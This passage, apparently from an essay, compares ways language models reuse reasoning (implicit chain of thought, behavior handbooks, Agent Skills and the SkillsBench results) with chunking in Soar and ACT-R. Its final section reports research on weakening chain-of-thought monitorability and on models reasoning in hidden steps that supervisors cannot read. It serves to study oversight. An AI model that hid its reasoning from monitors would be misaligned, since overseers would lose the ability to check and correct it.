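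*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) points out that written steps show a model during training how to reach the answer and serve as scratch paper when it solves a problem. Training on questions and answers alone loses both benefits. The method in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) kept the first by using a teacher model that writes its steps. To multiply 12 by 3, the teacher writes 6 + 30 and then 36. A second network learns to use the question alone to predict the teacher's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the teacher as it works.

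The 2024 method needs no second network. The model first learns to multiply 12 by 34 by writing 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. Further training gradually removes the intermediate steps until the model goes straight from the question to 408. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. There are almost $10^{18}$ such pairs, so the model must have learned a procedure that works for new numbers rather than memorizing each answer as a memo table does.

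### A handbook of behaviors

A model that has no stored formula for the sum of a geometric series may derive it again in every problem that needs it. Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, had a model write down such recurring pieces of reasoning as "behaviors", short instructions with names. The model makes them in three steps:

1. It solves a problem with written reasoning.
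2. It reads its own solution, looks for errors, and considers which general techniques would have made the solution shorter or safer.
3. It writes each technique as a one-line instruction and adds it to a handbook.

For example, after finding the area of a circle of radius 4, the model might store the instruction that the area of a circle is π times the radius squared.

In one published solution, a model used the handbook to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. It cited a behavior for counting all outcomes, which gave 36. It then counted six outcomes in which the first die shows a 5 and six in which the second does. This counted the double 5 twice, so the model cited a behavior for correcting such overlaps and got 11/36. The model still had to solve the problem, but it didn't have to work out each technique again.

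Didolkar and colleagues built one handbook from 1,000 questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, using all the model's solutions, correct or not. The only safeguard was the model's review of its own work, whereas explanation-based generalization requires a proof before storing anything. A false behavior may still do less damage than an over-general chunk, because the model reads it as advice and can ignore it.

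This handbook had 785 behaviors, sorted by subject, and the model received those for the subject of the question. For AIME, a harder American mathematics exam, the researchers obtained 1,457 behaviors from 16 solutions to each of 60 questions from 2022 and 2023. A separate program turned each behavior and each new question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the model received the 40 behaviors whose lists were closest to the question's.

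With the handbook, two models matched or improved on their usual accuracy while writing up to 46% fewer tokens. Exam mathematics is probably a favourable case, since the same techniques come up year after year. Didolkar and colleagues also note that the model gets all its behaviors at the start and cannot look up another if it needs one later.

They also tested whether a model could use behaviors to improve its answer to the same question. They compared it with a model that reread and revised its first attempt. The version with behaviors was up to 10% more accurate but wrote more tokens. Its behaviors came from 16 attempts at the question, while the other version revised a single attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than from storing them as behaviors.

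### From the handbook into the weights

The same researchers then tried to make the handbook unnecessary. They had a teacher model solve a set of problems twice, once in the ordinary way and once using behaviors it had drawn from the same problems. They trained four smaller models on each set of solutions, without giving them the behaviors themselves in training or testing.

On AIME questions, the models trained on solutions written with behaviors were more accurate at nearly every length limit, and they wrote less. The proportion of correct answers was almost the same in both training sets, 44.4% and 42.7%, so better answers do not explain the gain. The models must have benefited mainly from the reasoning in the solutions. Part of the gain may also come from the length limits, which ranged from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, because a model that writes less is more likely to finish within them.

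The trained models still wrote out their reasoning, so training had shortened their deliberation without replacing it. Compilation in ACT-R is similarly gradual.

### Skill libraries and workflow memories

Other systems store whole procedures. Voyager, a 2023 program that played Minecraft, wrote a piece of code for each task, tested it in the game, and saved it with a description if it worked. Code it wrote later could call the saved pieces. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), by Wang, Mao and colleagues, saved procedures for tasks on websites. A language model read records of completed tasks, picked out recurring sequences of actions, and replaced particulars such as the name of a product with variables. It chose these variables without a proof of the kind STRIPS used to determine which names could vary.

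Since late 2025, many developers have used Agent Skills, a format introduced by the AI company Anthropic. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The software that connects a model to its tools, known as a harness, shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the ones it judges relevant. The description serves the same purpose as a production rule's conditions, but the model judges whether the skill applies by reading the description. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted more than two million public skills, up from about 37,000 in January 2026, although skills that appear in several sources count more than once.

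They also measured how much skills help, using a benchmark of 87 tasks from eight fields. A program checks each result. To keep the skills from revealing the answers, they required each skill to cover a class of problems and rejected any that contained details of the solution. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, with and without the skills.

Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7, probably because the models already knew more of the standard methods there. In one task, reusing stored computations from a language model, success rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

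The skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a far more elaborate method than necessary, or led the model away from a better method it would otherwise have used. Li and colleagues attribute this to skills that describe one correct procedure but not when it applies. Practice on the water-jar problems had a similar effect on people. However, the largest drop was only 7.4 points, and with three attempts per task and combination, some of the small drops may be due to chance.

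The skills came from public collections and from contributors with experience in each field, not from the models' own reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that models can use a written procedure, but not that they can write a good one.

### Skills that agents write themselves

Li and colleagues tested this separately with three combinations of harness and model. Each agent first wrote its own skills with a dedicated tool, then attempted the task with only those skills.

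| Harness and model | Success without skills | Change with the supplied skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

All three did worse than they did with no skills. The records of their work suggest several reasons. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, and sometimes it wrote a skill instead of working on the task. Some skills also contained errors presented as fact.

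The behavior handbook drew on problems that the model had already worked through, which may explain why these results seem to contradict its success. In *SkillsBench*, the agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no solution to learn from. Similarly, STRIPS could not build a macro-operator before it had found a plan. Etzioni's STATIC did learn good rules without solving any problems, but it had exact descriptions of every operator, while the agents had only their general knowledge.

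The results therefore show that an agent's written advice can be worse than no advice, not that agents cannot learn from experience. That risk is a reason to test a skill before keeping it, as PRODIGY and COMPOSER did with their rules.

Several projects now revise skills automatically, but their results are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 tasks from *SkillsBench* and reports that only 79 of them were among the 86 used by an earlier project, SkillRevise. Some of the shared tasks had also changed in the meantime. Another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, groups its tasks into families of several examples each, which should make it easier to test whether a skill learned on one problem helps with another.

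### Comparison with Soar and ACT-R

Some researchers draw directly on the older architectures. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, identified patterns that recur in architectures such as Soar and looked for them in systems built on language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) also cites Laird's introduction to Soar and the original paper on chunking.

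Soar builds a chunk automatically and takes its conditions from a record of the rules that fired. A language model has no such record when it writes a behavior or a skill, so it has to infer which parts of its reasoning were important and can leave out a condition the solution depended on. The skills without limits on their use have the same fault as an over-general chunk, although a person may have written them.

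Unlike a Soar agent, a language model can read what it has stored. It can compare two behaviors, detect a conflict between them, or rewrite one after a failure.

Training the handbook's methods into the model's weights is the closest parallel to ACT-R. Didolkar and colleagues call their handbook a procedural memory because it contains methods rather than facts. In ACT-R's terms, however, an instruction that the model has to look up and interpret is declarative, and it becomes procedural only through training. ACT-R keeps its older rules, which can take over if a new one fails, whereas training changes the network itself, so a developer needs a copy of the earlier weights to restore the old behaviour.

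### Whether the utility problem returns

A network spends no time matching learned rules. The computation for each token depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, not on how much the network has learned, so training a model on a million solved problems does not slow it down.

Storing knowledge in weights has different drawbacks. Suppose that training a model to skip certain steps takes as much compute as generating 100 million tokens and saves 1,000 tokens on each problem. The training reduces total compute only after 100,000 problems. Training for one task can also make a network worse at others, and nobody can remove the harmful part as easily as PRODIGY could delete a rule.

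A library does add work to each problem, since the system has to find the relevant entries and the model has to read them. Minton's utility formula applies to this work too. Suppose the model reads 40 behaviors of 40 tokens each, and that reading a token takes a fifth as much compute as writing one. Reading the 1,600 extra tokens then takes as much compute as writing 320. If the behaviors cut the reasoning by 46%, they save 3,680 tokens on a solution of 8,000 and are well worth reading. On a solution of 500 tokens they save only 230, so reading them takes more compute than it saves.

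Didolkar and colleagues argue that the computation needed to read the behaviors is manageable. The system can process them in advance and reuse the result, and reading is much faster than writing because the model can take in many tokens at once. They also expect their retrieval method to work for very large libraries, although they tested it on fewer than 1,500 behaviors. The method always returns the 40 closest entries, even if none of them is useful. Any irrelevant behavior it returns takes up space in the model's context, the text it can consider at one time, whereas a production rule that doesn't match stays out of working memory.

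*SkillsBench* provides some evidence that too much stored text is harmful. Tasks with one skill improved by 18.0 points and those with two or three by 19.0, but those with four or more improved by only 10.1. The gains varied even more with the length of the instructions. Compact skills brought gains of 19.0 points, standard ones 21.5, detailed ones 14.5, and comprehensive ones only 0.7. For these figures, Li and colleagues compared different tasks rather than shorter and longer versions of a skill on the same task, so the tasks with long instructions may have been harder to help with.

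If the pattern is real, it differs from the utility problem in Soar, where a chunk that was slow to match made the system slower but did not make a correct answer wrong. Unnecessary text can change what a language model does, so a library that has grown too large may reduce accuracy as well as speed. The nearest precedent is the experiment in which extra, correct clauses made a SAT solver search for longer.

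Li and colleagues suggest that each skill should include an estimate of its token and tool use, the limits within which it applies, and a simpler method to fall back on. This would give the model some of the information that PRODIGY obtained by measurement, but the skill author's estimate could be wrong.

The *SkillsBench* agents also had an easier choice than most agents in ordinary use, because each task came with a small set of skills selected for it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to test the more usual situation by comparing agents that have no skill, agents given a selected skill, and agents that choose from an installed library, each with and without memories of earlier work. The library condition is the closest of the three to the one in which Soar's researchers found that learning could slow a system down.

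### Reasoning that models do not write down

Training can remove written steps, but models also answer difficult questions without writing any steps when nobody has trained them to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability because people who supervise AI systems often rely on reading the systems' reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this supervision possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

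The institute tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model took.

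In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when they have lower perplexity after their initial training on text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. Some changes to the network's design also helped. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without writing.

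A correct answer without written working does not show that these models have compiled their reasoning. A compiled rule gives in one step a result that the system first reached by deliberation. The model may instead have reached the answer through several unwritten steps, or may never have deliberated about it.

A model that answers without writing out its reasoning may still be taking several steps. A network passes each token through many layers, and later layers can use what earlier ones have computed. A model that answers 408 to 12 × 34 might work out 48 and 360 in its early layers and add them in later ones. That would be deliberation at the time of need, even though none of it appears in the text. Some designs allow more of these steps, such as looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a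 looped transformer.

Some researchers build models to reason this way on purpose. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes a family of methods that aim to keep reasoning in several steps while using less text. Coconut trains the model on whether its final answer is right, CODI trains it to imitate a whole course of written reasoning, and *SIM-CoT* itself gives the model feedback on each hidden step. These models still deliberate, but in steps that people cannot read directly, rather than replacing deliberation with a rule.

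The model may also never have deliberated about such problems. Wang and colleagues connect unwritten reasoning to how well a model predicts text, and most models learn to predict text largely from human writing. That writing includes many worked solutions, so one could say that the model has compiled other people's reasoning. Even then, the model would not have worked out the answer itself in an earlier episode, whereas Soar does so before it forms each chunk.

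The difference matters to someone who wants to know the reasons for an answer. The argument that compilation hides reasoning depends on the system skipping the intermediate states. If the model still computes 48 and 360, researchers might find those values in its hidden states, but if it has learned to produce 408 directly, there may be no intermediate values to find.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning does not settle which of these happened. It may write 48 + 360 because that is the usual way to explain the answer, even if the network did something else the first time. Researchers could get better evidence by changing the hidden states that seem to represent 48 and checking whether the answer changes as the sum predicts. To show that the model had compiled its own reasoning, they would also need its training history, including an earlier version that reached the answer only by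 writing out the steps. The 2024 multiplication experiment has such a history because its designers themselves removed the steps.
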